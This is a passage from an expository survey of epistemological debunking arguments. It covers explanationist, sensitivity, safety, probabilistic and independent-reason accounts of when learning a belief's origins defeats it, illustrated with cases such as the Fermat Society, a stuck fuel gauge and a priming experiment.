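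Even a sensible restriction may not be enough. Whenever Jack hears that a proton has passed through a cloud chamber (a device in which particles leave visible trails), he tends to believe that there is a streak in the chamber. He hears that this has just happened and forms the belief without looking. Then he learns that a mad neuroscientist who knew no physics implanted the tendency in him because she liked the sound of the words "proton" and "streak". That should undermine his belief, even though the proton explains both the streak and, through what he heard, his belief in it.

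Korman and Locke's third proposal is that the facts that explain a belief must support it. Past sunrises support Sonny's belief by induction, even though they don't cause tomorrow's sunrise. The proton alone doesn't support Jack's belief, because inferring streaks from protons requires a further claim about what protons do. Nysha believed in the butterflies partly because books labelled as non-fiction have usually been right, and this one was labelled as non-fiction. Those facts would normally support her belief, but they don't once we take into account that the author made it all up. So the facts have to support the belief given everything else the person ought to accept.

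One might complain that this last clause makes the account empty, because it takes for granted which facts support which beliefs. Korman and Locke have some sympathy with the complaint, but they think it would be stranger if defeat had nothing to do with support. *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* argues further that the things a person ought to accept may include the claim that her belief's origin defeats it, and whether she ought to accept that claim is part of what the account was supposed to settle. The paper proposes instead that a belief is defeated when the believer thinks it has no explanatory connection to whatever makes it true. The objection seems harmless in Nysha's case, because she can find out that the author made things up without first settling any question about defeat. It is more serious for G. A. Cohen, whose belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction rests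 on arguments against Quine. He wanted to know whether those arguments still support the belief, given what he knows about Oxford.

The fourth repair deals with a case that the support version gets wrong. Sonya is in a lit room and can't tell whether the light comes from the ceiling lamps or from an open skylight. She sees two switches on the wall, one labelled "lights" that is on and one labelled "skylight" that is in the closed position. She concludes that the lights are on and the skylight is closed. Then she learns that both switches control a different room. Her belief about the lights is now plainly defeated. But from her point of view, the lights' being on helps to explain the belief, since it let her see the switches. The fact that the lights are on also supports the belief as strongly as anything could.

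What has gone wrong is that the lights only helped her to see the switches. She never treated their being on as a reason. Her reason was the position of a switch, which tells her nothing about her own room. Korman and Locke therefore count only the facts that the person treats as reasons, which she may do automatically and without thinking about it. They then shorten the principle:

- If someone is not entitled to believe that the facts she treats as reasons for believing p support that belief, given everything else she ought to accept, then her belief that p is defeated.

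The word "explain" has disappeared, but they argue that the idea remains, because a person can treat a fact as a reason only if it helps to explain what she believes. Suppose Edmund's mother wants to deceive him about whether the pond has frozen. She tells him that the temperature fell well below freezing last night, although she thinks it didn't. By chance, what she says is true. Edmund believes her and infers that there is ice on the pond, but he isn't responding to the cold night, because it had no influence on what she told him.

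The shorter principle has a drawback. Suppose Maya, a reader like Nysha, has been persuaded by a clever but mistaken argument that people can respond to facts that have no influence on them. She might reasonably think that she is responding to the butterflies themselves, and then the principle doesn't count her belief as defeated. Korman and Locke accept this, and say that the debunker must first argue Maya out of her theory. They add that anyone who dislikes this result can keep the longer version of the principle, which mentions explanation. The resulting view is less about Harman's question of whether moral facts explain moral judgments. It is closer to the requirement that a person's reasons be good ones, with an account of how learning about a belief's origins can show that they aren't.

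### The Gala apples

Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, object to all of these versions with an imagined case. When Gabby was a child and had never seen or heard of a Gala apple, a random cosmic event made her believe that ripe Gala apples are red. The event also made it impossible for any later experience or reasoning to strengthen or weaken the belief. As an adult she saw plenty of ripe Gala apples, which were red, and then learned about the cosmic event. Nothing that explains her belief involves apples, so every version of explanationism seems to imply that the belief is defeated. Bourget and Mendelovici think it obviously isn't, because she has seen the apples. They also give more realistic examples, such as a woman with an unshakable innate belief that parents must care for their children, who later comes across a strong philosophical argument for it.

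Explanationists can find an answer in Korman and Locke's paper, which appeared before the objection. Korman and Locke describe a belief as defeated relative to its current grounds, and allow that someone may rationally go on believing if she has other good grounds. Gabby has such grounds, but it is odd to say that she goes on believing because of them when by stipulation they have no effect on her. One could reply that she has excellent reason to believe that Gala apples are red, but that her belief isn't based on it. She would then be like the wishful investor who made no use of his sound financial statements. Her belief would be unjustified as she holds it, but still what she ought to believe. This seems to me to blunt the objection, but it leaves explanationism as a view about how beliefs are held, and a debunker usually wants to show that people have no good reason for their beliefs at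 all.

Explanationists could instead apply their test to each justification separately. The cosmic event debunks whatever support Gabby's belief had before she saw any apples, but the apples themselves explain her experiences, so the justification from those experiences survives. Bourget and Mendelovici agree that this handles the original case, but they then revise the case. Suppose Gabby infers that ripe Gala apples are not blue from her fixed belief that they are red. The cosmic event still explains why she has this justification, so the new test wrongly rejects a good inference.

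Bourget and Mendelovici also describe Frankie, who has been convinced by sophisticated arguments that physical things never cause experiences. He believes that he sees red squares exactly when there are red squares in front of him, but that this is an inexplicable lucky accident. Bourget and Mendelovici think his experience still justifies him in believing that a red square is there, because he takes the experience to be a reliable sign of one. An explanationist can more easily deny that the belief is justified in this case. We would want to know how Frankie learned of the correlation, and if he learned of it by looking, he was relying on experiences that he thinks no red square ever caused. Bourget and Mendelovici conclude that explanations matter only as clues to how probable the evidence would be if the belief were false.

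### An unexplained coincidence

A last version of the argument needs no rule about justification. Bhogal (2022), in *What's the coincidence in debunking?*, begins with the claim that if moral truths are fully independent of us, their match with our moral beliefs is a big coincidence. He adds that we have reason to reject theories that imply big coincidences, so we have reason to give up either the match or the independence. This is close to the third step of Street's dilemma, but the same reasoning also applies outside philosophy. Radiation left over from the early universe has almost the same temperature, 2.725 kelvin, in regions that, on one version of the Big Bang theory, were always too far apart to affect each other. The uniformity would be a coincidence on that version, which counted as a powerful reason to reject the version.

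Bhogal mainly argues that a common explanation doesn't always remove a coincidence. Suppose you and I each toss a coin once a day in our own homes, and the two coins always land the same way. The Big Bang is a cause of every toss, but the match is still a coincidence. Or suppose a boy throws two balls, which collide in the air and fly off towards different balconies, where each hits a piano and strikes a high A. The collision explains both notes, but their agreement is no less of a fluke. So even if a realist finds something that explains both our moral beliefs and the moral truths, the match between them may still be a coincidence.

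The realist could also accept the coincidence, as Dworkin's taxpayer did when she counted herself lucky. Korman illustrates this reply with a teacher who learns from the class roster that all thirty of next term's students are called Sam. The coincidence is remarkable, but the roster is good evidence of it. The realist may say that her moral intuitions are likewise good evidence that our moral beliefs are mostly correct. But the teacher trusts the roster because she assumes that the students' names explain what is printed on it. If she learned that someone had filled it in without knowing who had enrolled, she would have no reason to expect thirty Sams.

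## Sensitivity, safety and probability

An explanationist would say that the teacher should stop trusting the roster because nothing connects it to the students. Another answer is that the roster would have listed thirty Sams no matter who had enrolled. On this view, a belief's origin matters only because it shows how the belief varies with the truth. Korman and Locke, in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, give the example of someone who consults a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers, to find out who has a crush on them. Everyone agrees that this person should drop the resulting beliefs once they realize the ball is a toy. Philosophers disagree about whether the lack of an explanatory connection to the facts is itself a reason to drop the beliefs, or matters only because beliefs without such a connection are usually unreliable.

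The two answers differ on beliefs that could not have been false, which include mathematical beliefs and perhaps the most basic moral ones. Bhogal thinks there is a good debunking argument against non-naturalist views of morality if the explanationists are right, but not if their opponents are.

### Sensitivity

A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. The simplest principle built on this idea is:

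- If someone learns that she would have believed p even if p had been false, she is no longer justified in believing p.

This works well for Kahane's example of a doting mother, who would have admired her son's choice even if it had not been admirable. But Roger White gives two counterexamples in *You Just Believe That Because…*.

One case involves the disjunction "p, or I do not believe p". Suppose p is the claim that you have hands. You have excellent grounds for believing this, and it follows that either you have hands or you do not believe that you do. This disjunction would be false only if you lacked hands but believed you had them. You would then presumably still accept the disjunction, because it follows from what you would believe. So your belief in it is insensitive. You can work this out by reflection alone, and it gives you no reason to doubt the disjunction, which is an obvious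 consequence of something you know.

White's other example is a juror who has heard from two witnesses and seen the defendant's fingerprints on the weapon. To convict him, she has to reject the theory that conspirators framed him and arranged for this evidence to appear. If they had, she would have the same evidence and would still reject the theory. Her rejection is therefore insensitive, but if that obliged her to suspend judgment about the theory, she could never convict anyone.

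The sensitivity principle also has trouble with Sonny's belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something were going to prevent the sunrise, he would probably still expect the sun to rise, since nothing would have gone wrong yet. Here sensitivity does no better than the naive explanationist principle.

### Safety and Modal Security

A belief is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong about the matter. Sonny's belief is safe, because the sun rises tomorrow in every situation much like the actual one. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, define both safety and sensitivity relative to the person's actual method. They explain why with Robert Nozick's case of a grandmother who sees her grandson and judges that he is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her that he was well, so she would have believed it anyway. But she would then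 have relied on their word. If we hold fixed her actual method, looking at him, her belief is sensitive after all.

They also require that the person could not easily have been wrong about similar questions. Suppose a diner works out tips by rules that usually give wrong answers but happen to give $2.00 as 20% of $9.98. She could not have got that sum wrong, because her rules always give that answer, which is always correct to the nearest cent. Her belief still counts as unsafe, because the same rules would have given her wrong answers for other bills.

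Clarke-Doane and Baras then defend a principle they call Modal Security:

- If evidence undermines our belief that p, it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or to doubt that it is safe.

Here, evidence "undermines" a belief if it is an undercutting defeater. If you learn that you took a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either p or its opposite, you have reason to think you could easily have believed the opposite, so your belief looks unsafe. If you learn that you always overrate yourself, your high opinion of your driving looks insensitive.

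The principle does not imply that every unsafe belief must be given up. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine a mad scientist who would have put your brain in a vat unless a die landed on six, which it did. You could easily have been wrong about having hands, but learning this gives you no reason to doubt that you have them now.

If Modal Security is true, many debunking arguments about necessary truths fail. Clarke-Doane and Baras grant, for the sake of argument, that the best explanation of our moral beliefs does not imply that any of them is true. They deny that this gives us reason to doubt that the beliefs are safe or sensitive. Korman and Locke, who reject the conclusion, set out the case for safety using the belief that it is good to feed one's children:

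1. Survival is good and feeding children helps them survive, so feeding them is good in every situation much like ours.
2. Believing that it is good motivates parents to do it, so evolution favours the belief in every such situation.
3. We therefore could not easily have been wrong about whether it is good.

This argument doesn't use moral facts to explain anyone's moral beliefs, and its step 2 relies on evolution, which was supposed to threaten those beliefs. A debunker who says that evolution was bound to give us our moral beliefs makes them look safer. She would do better to argue that evolution could easily have given us different ones. Clarke-Doane and Baras agree that this would be a reason to doubt the safety of our moral beliefs, but it is a further claim about evolution, which doesn't follow from the fact that moral truths play no part in explaining those beliefs.

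For sensitivity, they distinguish basic moral principles from particular judgments. A basic principle says that anything with certain natural features is wrong, and philosophers usually hold that such a principle, if true, could not have been false. On the standard account of counterfactuals, any claim about what would follow from an impossible supposition is trivially true, so belief in the principle is trivially sensitive. A particular judgment, such as that Hitler was wicked, could have been false, but only if Hitler had behaved differently. We would then have judged him differently, much as Sturgeon said about the children and the cat.

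A trivial truth offers little reassurance, but Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that if we take the impossible supposition seriously, other basic beliefs fail in the same way. For example, if the same physical states had come with different conscious experiences, we would still have had the same beliefs about which experiences go with which states. A debunker who relies on this kind of insensitivity may have to give up many beliefs besides moral ones.

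Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, argue that versions of the principle are either too strong to be plausible or too weak to stop the debunker. They accept a weak version, on which evidence undermines a belief only if it leaves the person unjustified in thinking the belief is safe and sensitive. But they argue that our reason for thinking our moral beliefs are safe depends on moral beliefs, such as the claim in step 1 that survival is good. If the debunker's discovery undermines those beliefs, it also undermines our reason for thinking them safe.

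A stronger version would require positive evidence that the belief is unsafe or insensitive. That would block the debunker's argument, but it gives the wrong result about ordinary testimony. Wanda believes that worms are insects because Abe told her so, and she trusts Abe only because Ben vouched for him. Then Cas, whom she has every reason to trust, tells her that Ben is unreliable. Wanda should give up her belief about worms, although she has no evidence that Abe is unreliable. Clarke-Doane and Baras anticipated such cases and added a clause that lets evidence undermine a belief by undermining the further belief that the first is safe and sensitive. Korman and Locke reply that the debunker's discovery can satisfy this clause too, by undermining the original belief and thereby the further belief that it is safe and sensitive.

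Modal Security in this form doesn't seem able to refute the debunker by itself. But she still has to explain why a missing explanation undermines moral beliefs in the first place. It would help her to have a clear case in which someone should abandon a belief that still looks perfectly safe.

### The Fermat Society

Korman and Locke offer such a case. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Fred believes it because he remembers a mathematician friend telling him that someone had proved it. Then he learns that he heard this from a member of the Fermat Society, a group of Fermat's descendants who know nothing about any proof and have no interest in mathematics. They hope to profit from the theorem's fame by telling as many people as possible that someone has proved it. They targeted Fred because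 he likes to impress people with mathematical trivia, and they always convince the people they target.

Fred should obviously stop believing the theorem on this basis. Yet from his point of view the belief looks safe. If the theorem is true, it could not have been false, and the society was so determined that he could not easily have failed to believe it. The principle was supposed to explain why Fred should give up the theorem, so its defender cannot reply that he will no longer think his belief was safe once he has given it up.

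Clarke-Doane and Baras can reply that the answer depends on Fred's method. If his method was believing what the Fermat Society says about the theorem, it could not easily have given him a false belief. If it was believing people who neither know nor care whether what they say is true, it could have given him any number of false beliefs about mathematics, and his belief is unsafe. But it is hard to say which of these methods he used, and his method could also be described as believing testimony, which is usually a fairly good one. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and Clarke-Doane and Baras point out that nearly every theory of knowledge or justification faces some version of it.

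Their own examples involve computers that identify prime numbers. Jan learns that his computer had jammed and answered "prime" for the last ten numbers he entered, all of which were prime. None of those numbers could have been composite, and the jammed machine could not easily have given another answer. But Jan could easily have entered a composite number, and the machine would still have answered "prime", so his beliefs are unsafe.

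To rule out this response, a critic has to imagine a case in which the user could not have entered anything else and the machine could not have answered otherwise. Aya is in this position when she learns that her computer has been using a random number generator. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that trusting a random number generator is an unsafe method in general, even if this one could never have given a false answer. They also doubt that the case makes sense, since it is hard to see how a generator that gives prime numbers in every possible situation is random.

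That reply works better against Aya's case than against Fred's, because there is nothing incoherent about a determined publicity campaign. Fred's belief is unsafe if we describe his method as believing people who don't care about the truth, which is a natural description. But we seem to choose it because we already see that his informants had no contact with the mathematical facts. If so, the safety theorist is relying on the explanationist's idea to decide which method counts. Clarke-Doane and Baras concede that one can always describe the method behind our moral beliefs in a way that makes them unsafe or in a way that makes them safe.

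They also explain why a missing connection seems to matter in itself. In everyday cases, a belief with no explanatory connection to the facts is also unreliable. Someone who hallucinates a glass of water, for example, would usually be wrong about whether one is there. They think these cases shape our intuitions, which we then wrongly apply to truths that have no causes or effects. They add that a connection isn't enough. Any explanation of a belief trivially implies every truth of logic, even one that someone believes only because an authority decided the question by tossing a coin. This shows that implication alone is too weak a connection, though an explanationist could require a stronger one.

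Some theories of knowledge favour the debunker here. *Debunking epistemic achievement and undermining defeat* (2022) argues that Modal Security is false if knowledge is a "virtuous achievement" (roughly, getting things right through ability). Fred's case fits this idea, because even if he is bound to be right about the theorem, mathematical ability played no part in his being right.

### The fuel gauge

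Whether a belief is safe or sensitive depends on what would have happened in other situations. The Bayesian version of the view uses the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim over its denial. This ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. To update her belief, a person multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio.

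White, like McBrayer, uses the example of a fuel gauge; the numbers here are invented. Before looking at the gauge, a driver thinks the probability that her tank is full is 0.5. A working gauge reads "Full" with probability 0.95 if the tank is full and 0.05 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 19, so a "Full" reading raises her odds from even to 19 to 1, or a probability of 0.95.

Now suppose there was a 40% chance all along that the gauge was stuck on "Full". A stuck gauge reads "Full" however much fuel is in the tank. The probability of a "Full" reading is therefore 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.97 if the tank is full, and 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.43 if it is not.

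| What she knows about the gauge | "Full" if the tank is full | "Full" if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the tank is full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 40% chance that it is stuck | 0.97 | 0.43 | about 2.3 | about 0.69 |
| It is certainly stuck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The 40% is the chance that the gauge is stuck, before she takes account of its reading. A stuck gauge always reads "Full" and a working one does so only half the time here, so seeing that reading raises the chance that it is stuck to about 57%. If a mechanic who already knew the reading had put the chance at 40%, her final probability would be 0.77 rather than 0.69. Debunkers who say that a belief is "40% likely to be the product of bias" need to be clear about whether they mean the chance before or after taking account of what the person believes.

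If the driver is certain that the gauge is stuck, she goes back to 0.5, the confidence her other evidence supported. If she had filled the tank yesterday and hardly driven since, she might have started at 0.9, and would return to 0.9 on learning that the gauge is stuck. If she had driven 400 miles since the last fill, she might have started at 0.1. A working gauge would have raised this to about 0.68, and learning that it is stuck would bring it back to 0.1. She would then think the tank is probably not full, but because of the mileage, not because the gauge is stuck. Likewise, someone who learns that a belief came from a worthless source should return to the confidence her other evidence supports, which need not mean denying what she believed.

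### A probabilistic test for debunking

Bourget and Mendelovici, having rejected explanationism because of cases like the Gala apples, turn this idea into a general criterion. If J is someone's justification for believing P, then:

- J is debunked if and only if she learns that J is no more probable if P is true than if P is false.

In symbols, she learns that p(J|P) is not greater than p(J|¬P), so the likelihood ratio is not above 1. When the probabilities are defined, this is equivalent to learning that J does not raise the probability of P. Bourget and Mendelovici give the example of Carlos, who thinks that Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class. Carlos then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob would have got an A whether or not he was a good student, so the grade is no longer evidence that he is one.

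Taken strictly, the criterion doesn't apply to the driver who thinks there is a 40% chance her gauge is stuck, because the reading still gives her some support. Bourget and Mendelovici prefer to treat justification and debunking as matters of degree, so they can say her justification is partly debunked.

The criterion also explains the case of White's juror. Imagine 10,000 defendants, of whom 1,000 are guilty, 10 are innocent but framed by a conspiracy, and the rest are innocent and haven't been framed. Suppose that evidence as strong as hers turns up against 900 of the guilty, all 10 of those framed, and one of the others. About 99% of the defendants who face such evidence are guilty, and about 1% are victims of a conspiracy. The juror's reason for rejecting the conspiracy theory is that such conspiracies are very rare, not the evidence, which makes a conspiracy about eleven times as likely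 as it was before. Her belief failed the sensitivity principle because the principle doesn't take into account how unlikely the theory was to begin with.

A chain of reasoning can also fail when every step looks sound. Ariadne learns that Vera got an A+ in an undergraduate class, infers that Vera is a good student, and infers from this that Excellent University will admit her to its graduate program. Ariadne then learns that the professor who gave the grade helps decide admissions and tends to block his best students. The grade is still evidence that Vera is a good student, and being a good student still makes admission more likely in general, but the grade is not evidence that she will get in. Bourget and Mendelovici therefore apply the test between each step and every later step, not just the next one.

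They conclude that debunking needs no special principle about the origins of beliefs. News about where a belief came from works the same way as the news about Alice's grading. The view is attractively simple, but it is harder to apply in the cases philosophers argue about most.

### Necessary truths and one's own beliefs

A moral realist might ask how likely she would be to think cruelty wrong if it were not wrong. If cruelty is necessarily wrong, the objective probability that it is not wrong is zero, and standard probability theory doesn't define probabilities conditional on something with a probability of zero. Clarke-Doane and Baras observe that the objective probability of a basic moral truth is 1, and that the probability of our believing it may be close to 1 as well. If so, the probability that we believe it correctly is also close to 1. But Fred could reassure himself in the same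 way. If Fermat's Last Theorem is true, its objective probability is 1, and the society was almost certain to get him to believe it. He still needs to know how confident he should be given his evidence, and Clarke-Doane and Baras say that this sort of probability is what is in dispute in the moral case.

Bourget and Mendelovici use subjective probabilities, which represent a person's own expectations, and suggest that the person temporarily set aside what they already believe about the matter. A man who knows that he has no lottery tickets can still say that he would have a 50% chance of winning if he had half of them. In the same way, Fred can set aside his belief in the theorem and ask how likely the society would have been to tell him about a proof if the theorem were false. It would have been just as likely, so his justification fails the test. We understand well enough what it is to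 be unsure of a theorem, though representing that uncertainty requires some departure from standard probability theory, in which anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of everything that follows from them.

It is less clear what the realist should set aside. If she drops only the belief that cruelty is wrong and still thinks that needless suffering is bad, she will suppose that cruelty could be permissible only if it caused no such suffering. People would then have been less likely to condemn it, so her condemning it is some evidence that it is wrong. If she drops all her moral beliefs, she will probably expect evolution to have made her condemn cruelty whether or not it is wrong, and the likelihood ratio falls to 1. Bourget and Mendelovici say we can settle such questions by stipulation, according to our interests, but a realist and a debunker have different interests.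 Bourget and Mendelovici also count a justification as failing the test when the probabilities are undefined, so a realist gains nothing by insisting that the question makes no sense.

Another difficulty is that people rarely use their own beliefs as evidence. For moral intuitions and other beliefs that seem justified without further reasons, Bourget and Mendelovici take the justification to be the fact that the person has the belief. They can then ask whether she would be more likely to have it if it were true. But when someone sees children burning a cat and judges that the act is wrong, her reason, if she has one, is what the children are doing to the cat, not the fact that she thinks it is wrong.

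The difficulty is greater when the person does have an argument. If the sleepless nurse did her sum correctly, the figures on the chart still support her answer, so if those figures are her justification, she has not learned that it fails the test. The same goes for G. A. Cohen and his arguments against Quine. To get the right result about the nurse, we have to treat her answer as a reading on a gauge that may be faulty. A colleague would naturally do this, but the nurse can do it only by setting aside her calculation, even if it was correct.

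## Independent reason to suspect error

Some philosophers think that the nurse must set her calculation aside, however good it was, because she can't use it to check whether tiredness spoiled it. Whether a debunking explanation works would then depend on what she can learn about her reliability in other ways. Vavova's solution to the puzzle of irrelevant influences uses this idea.

### Possible and probable error

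Vavova describes two conversations over coffee. In one, a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats, being stimulated to experience this chat. In the other, she confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to try a new technology on you. If it landed heads, she put your brain in a vat and is feeding you the experience of this conversation. If it landed tails, she just took you out for coffee. The remark tells you nothing new, because you already knew that such an error was possible, but the confession gives you evidence that its probability is about 50%.

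Vavova thinks only evidence of the second sort calls for a change of belief. She calls her rule the Good Independent Reason Principle:

- If someone has good independent reason to think that she is mistaken about p, she should revise her confidence in p to that extent, as far as she can.

Someone can be "mistaken" in believing p by being irrational, unreliable or overconfident, as well as by believing something false. A reason to think she is mistaken is "independent" if it relies neither on p nor on the arguments and evidence for p. Without that restriction, she could dismiss any doubt about her belief by pointing out that it is true.

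A stricter principle would require a believer to revise her belief whenever she lacks independent reason to think that she is *not* mistaken. Roger White suspects that such a demand lies behind Cohen's worry, and objects that it leads to general scepticism, since nobody has independent grounds for thinking that she isn't in a vat. Vavova also rejects the stricter principle. Her own principle doesn't lead to general scepticism in this way, because the mere possibility of being in a vat gives nobody a good reason to think that she is in one. It also requires no revision where setting the belief aside would leave the believer with nothing to reason from.

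The principle leaves open how far to revise, which depends on how strong the reason is, how bad the influence is and how much it affected the belief. The revision can also be upward. A doctor who learns that anxiety makes her underrate her patients' chances should become more hopeful. A person who learns that something has distorted her thinking, but not how, may have no way to correct for it.

### The priming experiment

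In Vavova's main example, you take part in an experiment. You watch a short video, then read some data on whether contact with pets helps chronically ill elderly patients, a subject you know nothing about. The data seem overwhelming, so you buy your grandmother a puppy on the way home. The experimenters then email you to say that they put subliminal messages in half the subjects' videos to prime them towards one reading of the data. Every primed subject came to believe what the messages suggested. The experimenters can't tell you which group you were in.

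You may have been in the unprimed group and read the data correctly. But you can't argue that, since pet therapy works and you believe it works, you were lucky enough not to be primed. The experimenter could fairly say that she was lucky not to be primed, because she has no particular reason to think that anyone primed her.

We can use invented numbers to illustrate how much confidence you should lose. Imagine many experiments like this one, on different questions, with 100 primed and 100 unprimed subjects in all. All the primed subjects and 40 of the unprimed ones believe the conclusion. Suppose primed believers are right half the time and unprimed believers are right 90% of the time.

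| | Believers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Primed | 100 | 50 |
| Unprimed | 40 | 36 |
| Total | 140 | 86 |

Of the 140 believers, 100 were primed, so the chance that you were primed is about 71%. This is higher than the 50% implied by the group sizes alone because being convinced is a sign of priming, just as a "Full" reading was a sign that the gauge had stuck. Since 86 of the 140 are right, your confidence in your belief should be about 0.61. If only 10 of the unprimed subjects had found the data convincing, the chance that you were primed would be 91% and your confidence should be about 0.54.

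This calculation uses the fact that you believe in pet therapy, but it doesn't assume that the belief is true or that the data support it. Someone who had never seen the data could do the same calculation.

### What would let Cohen off

Vavova tests her principle on several versions of Cohen's story. In one, Oxford and Harvard toss a coin to decide which of two excellent chefs each will hire. One chef secretly puts antidepressants in the food, and the drug's side effects include false beliefs that no facts can change. Cohen knows all this except which university hired which chef, so there is a 50% chance that he ate the drugged food, and he should lose confidence.

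Vavova thinks Cohen probably has to revise his belief in the real case too, where no drugs are involved. Cohen considered the two universities equally good places to train as a philosopher, and his years at Oxford didn't change his mind about that. If there is a fact about whether the analytic/synthetic distinction is sound, most of the graduates of one university have got it wrong. Leaving aside the distinction and the arguments about it, Cohen has no reason to think that the Harvard graduates are the ones who are wrong. He can't argue that Harvard must have been the worse place to train on the grounds that it would have taught him to reject a sound distinction.

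Other facts about the universities could change this verdict. If Quine was charismatic and Ayer dull, Harvard's students were more likely to have been swayed by their teacher's personality. The same would be true if charismatic teachers have more influence in small, concentrated departments and Harvard's was more concentrated than Oxford's. Vavova doesn't claim that either was the case, but Cohen could keep his view if he had reason to believe it. He could do so even if he had learned about the influence of charismatic teachers in a psychology course that only Oxford offered, since such a course has nothing to do with the distinction. It should also help him if Oxford graduates had been right more often about questions that were later settled. He couldn't appeal to the superior quality of Oxford's arguments for the distinction, because he would be relying on his own assessment of those arguments.

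Even if Quine won over his students by personal magnetism, that still doesn't show that Ayer's students judged well. It only removes Cohen's reason to think that he is as likely to be wrong as Harvard's students are, and the principle requires no more than that. One might think the principle too lenient, since a person who never wonders where her opinions came from will seldom have reason to suspect them.

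### Gray cases

Part of the answer may be that learning about an influence on a belief can give someone reason to investigate without giving her enough reason to abandon the belief. Suppose an auditor approves a charity's accounts, and a colleague mentions that the auditor's mother used to volunteer there. Cases like this fall in a gray area. The news is more worrying than Schechter's hunger, because the auditor may have been a little too trusting, but less worrying than hearing that a hypnotist planted her verdict.

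The auditor can investigate the influence itself, perhaps by checking whether she accepted more figures without receipts than usual. If she learns nothing from that, she can look for further evidence about the accounts. Or she can give the same papers to someone with no connection to the charity. If he approves them too, she learns that her evidence was good enough, but not that she read it properly.

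Whether a case is gray depends on what the person knows about the influence. The auditor should withdraw her approval if she learns that the charity still pays her mother a salary and that she herself approved the payroll without proper scrutiny. But if she learns that her mother volunteered for a different charity with a similar name, she can disregard the connection.

It is debatable whether she does anything wrong by not investigating. Her job may require her to investigate. But considered only as a believer, she could be entitled to keep a belief that her evidence still supports, and the remark about her mother would then give her a reason to check but not a duty. This is compatible with Vavova's principle, because a weak reason to suspect error calls for a small loss of confidence. Whether a small doubt is worth pursuing depends on other things, such as how much money is at stake.

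### Relying on reasoning and citing facts about it

Vavova's principle includes an independence requirement, the rule that someone whose reliability is in question must assess it without relying on the contested belief or the reasoning behind it. Christensen defends this requirement against several critics in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* (2018). He thinks that even if the chart supports the sleepless nurse's dose, someone in her position can't rationally conclude from this that fatigue hasn't affected her.

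The requirement would be absurd if it stopped people from considering how they had reasoned. Christensen therefore distinguishes relying on a piece of reasoning from citing facts about it. Suppose a student is taking a maths test that sometimes includes tempting wrong answers. She is drawn to answer C, then notices that it seems to count a 2 twice, and chooses A. A friend who usually does equally well chooses C. The student may stick with A. Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving think she may do so simply because C counts the 2 twice, which would break the requirement. Christensen replies that she has a permissible reason, since she *seemed* to spot a trick that her friend missed, and people in that position are usually right.

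To find out which reason justified dismissing the friend, Christensen changes the test. It now also contains correct answers that look like tricks, and the friend has been right in half of their past disagreements of this kind. The student's mathematical reasoning is the same as before, but she can no longer dismiss her friend. If that reasoning had been enough on the first test, it should have been enough on the second.

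He also compares two tests. The first is a multiple-choice test with five options per question, and the examiner has placed the right answers at random. Before reading a question, you should be 0.2 confident that the answer is C, which is 15. Then you read the question, 2.5 × (9 − 3), and become almost certain of C. On the second test, you work out the same sum and write down 15. You then learn that you had earlier taken a drug that makes people get four out of five such sums wrong while feeling perfectly clear-headed, so your confidence should fall to about 0.2.

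In each case you have a statistic that favours 0.2 and a calculation that proves the answer is 15. The calculation overwhelms the statistic in the first case but not in the second. Thomas Kelly, another critic, thinks the ordinary rule that people should consider all their evidence can explain such cases without an independence requirement. But the proof is part of the total evidence both times, so anyone who relies on that rule still has to explain why the proof counts for less after the drug. Christensen's explanation is that the drug gives you reason to distrust the calculation, so you can't rely on it fully.

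### The believer in a creator

Korman and Locke reject the demand to set the contested belief aside, at least when the question is whether the facts explain the belief, because they think meeting it would mean treating the belief as already defeated. So they let the woman who believes in a creator reply that the creator made evolution too, and her belief passes the test of whether the facts explain it. Nysha's belief about Namibian butterflies fails that test even when she is allowed to use the belief, since any butterflies there had nothing to do with an author who was making things up.

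Christensen's account suggests an answer to this. The requirement applies only while a person estimates how reliable she is. If the estimate is favourable, she can go back to using the belief and the reasoning behind it. For example, suppose your almanac and your friend's disagree about the population of Barcelona. You can't dismiss his just because yours gives a different figure. But if you learn that schoolchildren compiled his from random internet threads, you can trust yours again and use it to show him that his figure is wrong. Setting a belief aside while you make the estimate doesn't imply that the estimate will be unfavourable.

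The two sides may agree about the woman more often than this suggests. Vavova's principle requires a good independent reason to suspect error. The fact that evolution produced the woman's belief as a by-product may not be one, since a talent for algebra is also a by-product of evolution. But if psychologists showed that the tendency behind her belief also makes people see a designer behind patterns that a computer generated at random, she would have independent evidence that the tendency is unreliable. Under the independence requirement, she could not answer that the creator gave her the tendency, though she could under Korman and Locke's test.

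This is a serious problem for Korman and Locke. Any belief that includes an explanation of itself can pass their test, so a cult member who believes that a spirit guides every recruit's thoughts can give the same reply to a detailed history of his brainwashing. Korman and Locke can say that their principle describes one way of losing a justification and that there may be others. They could then accept the independence requirement for the sleepless nurse and the primed subject, where the question is whether someone judged the evidence well, but they would have to explain why the cult member's case differs.

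Defenders of the requirement must accept that a person who reasoned perfectly must sometimes give up a true belief because of misleading evidence about herself. They also cannot say exactly what to set aside. Christensen admits this, and considers it a greater threat to the requirement than any of the counterexamples. The same evidence can bear both on a question and on a person's ability to judge it, as other people's opinions often do. In a large dispute about economics or philosophy, almost anything a person believes may give her position some support. Christensen is inclined to exclude everything that directly supports the disputed claim, but he isn't confident that this will work.

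### The forbidden zones

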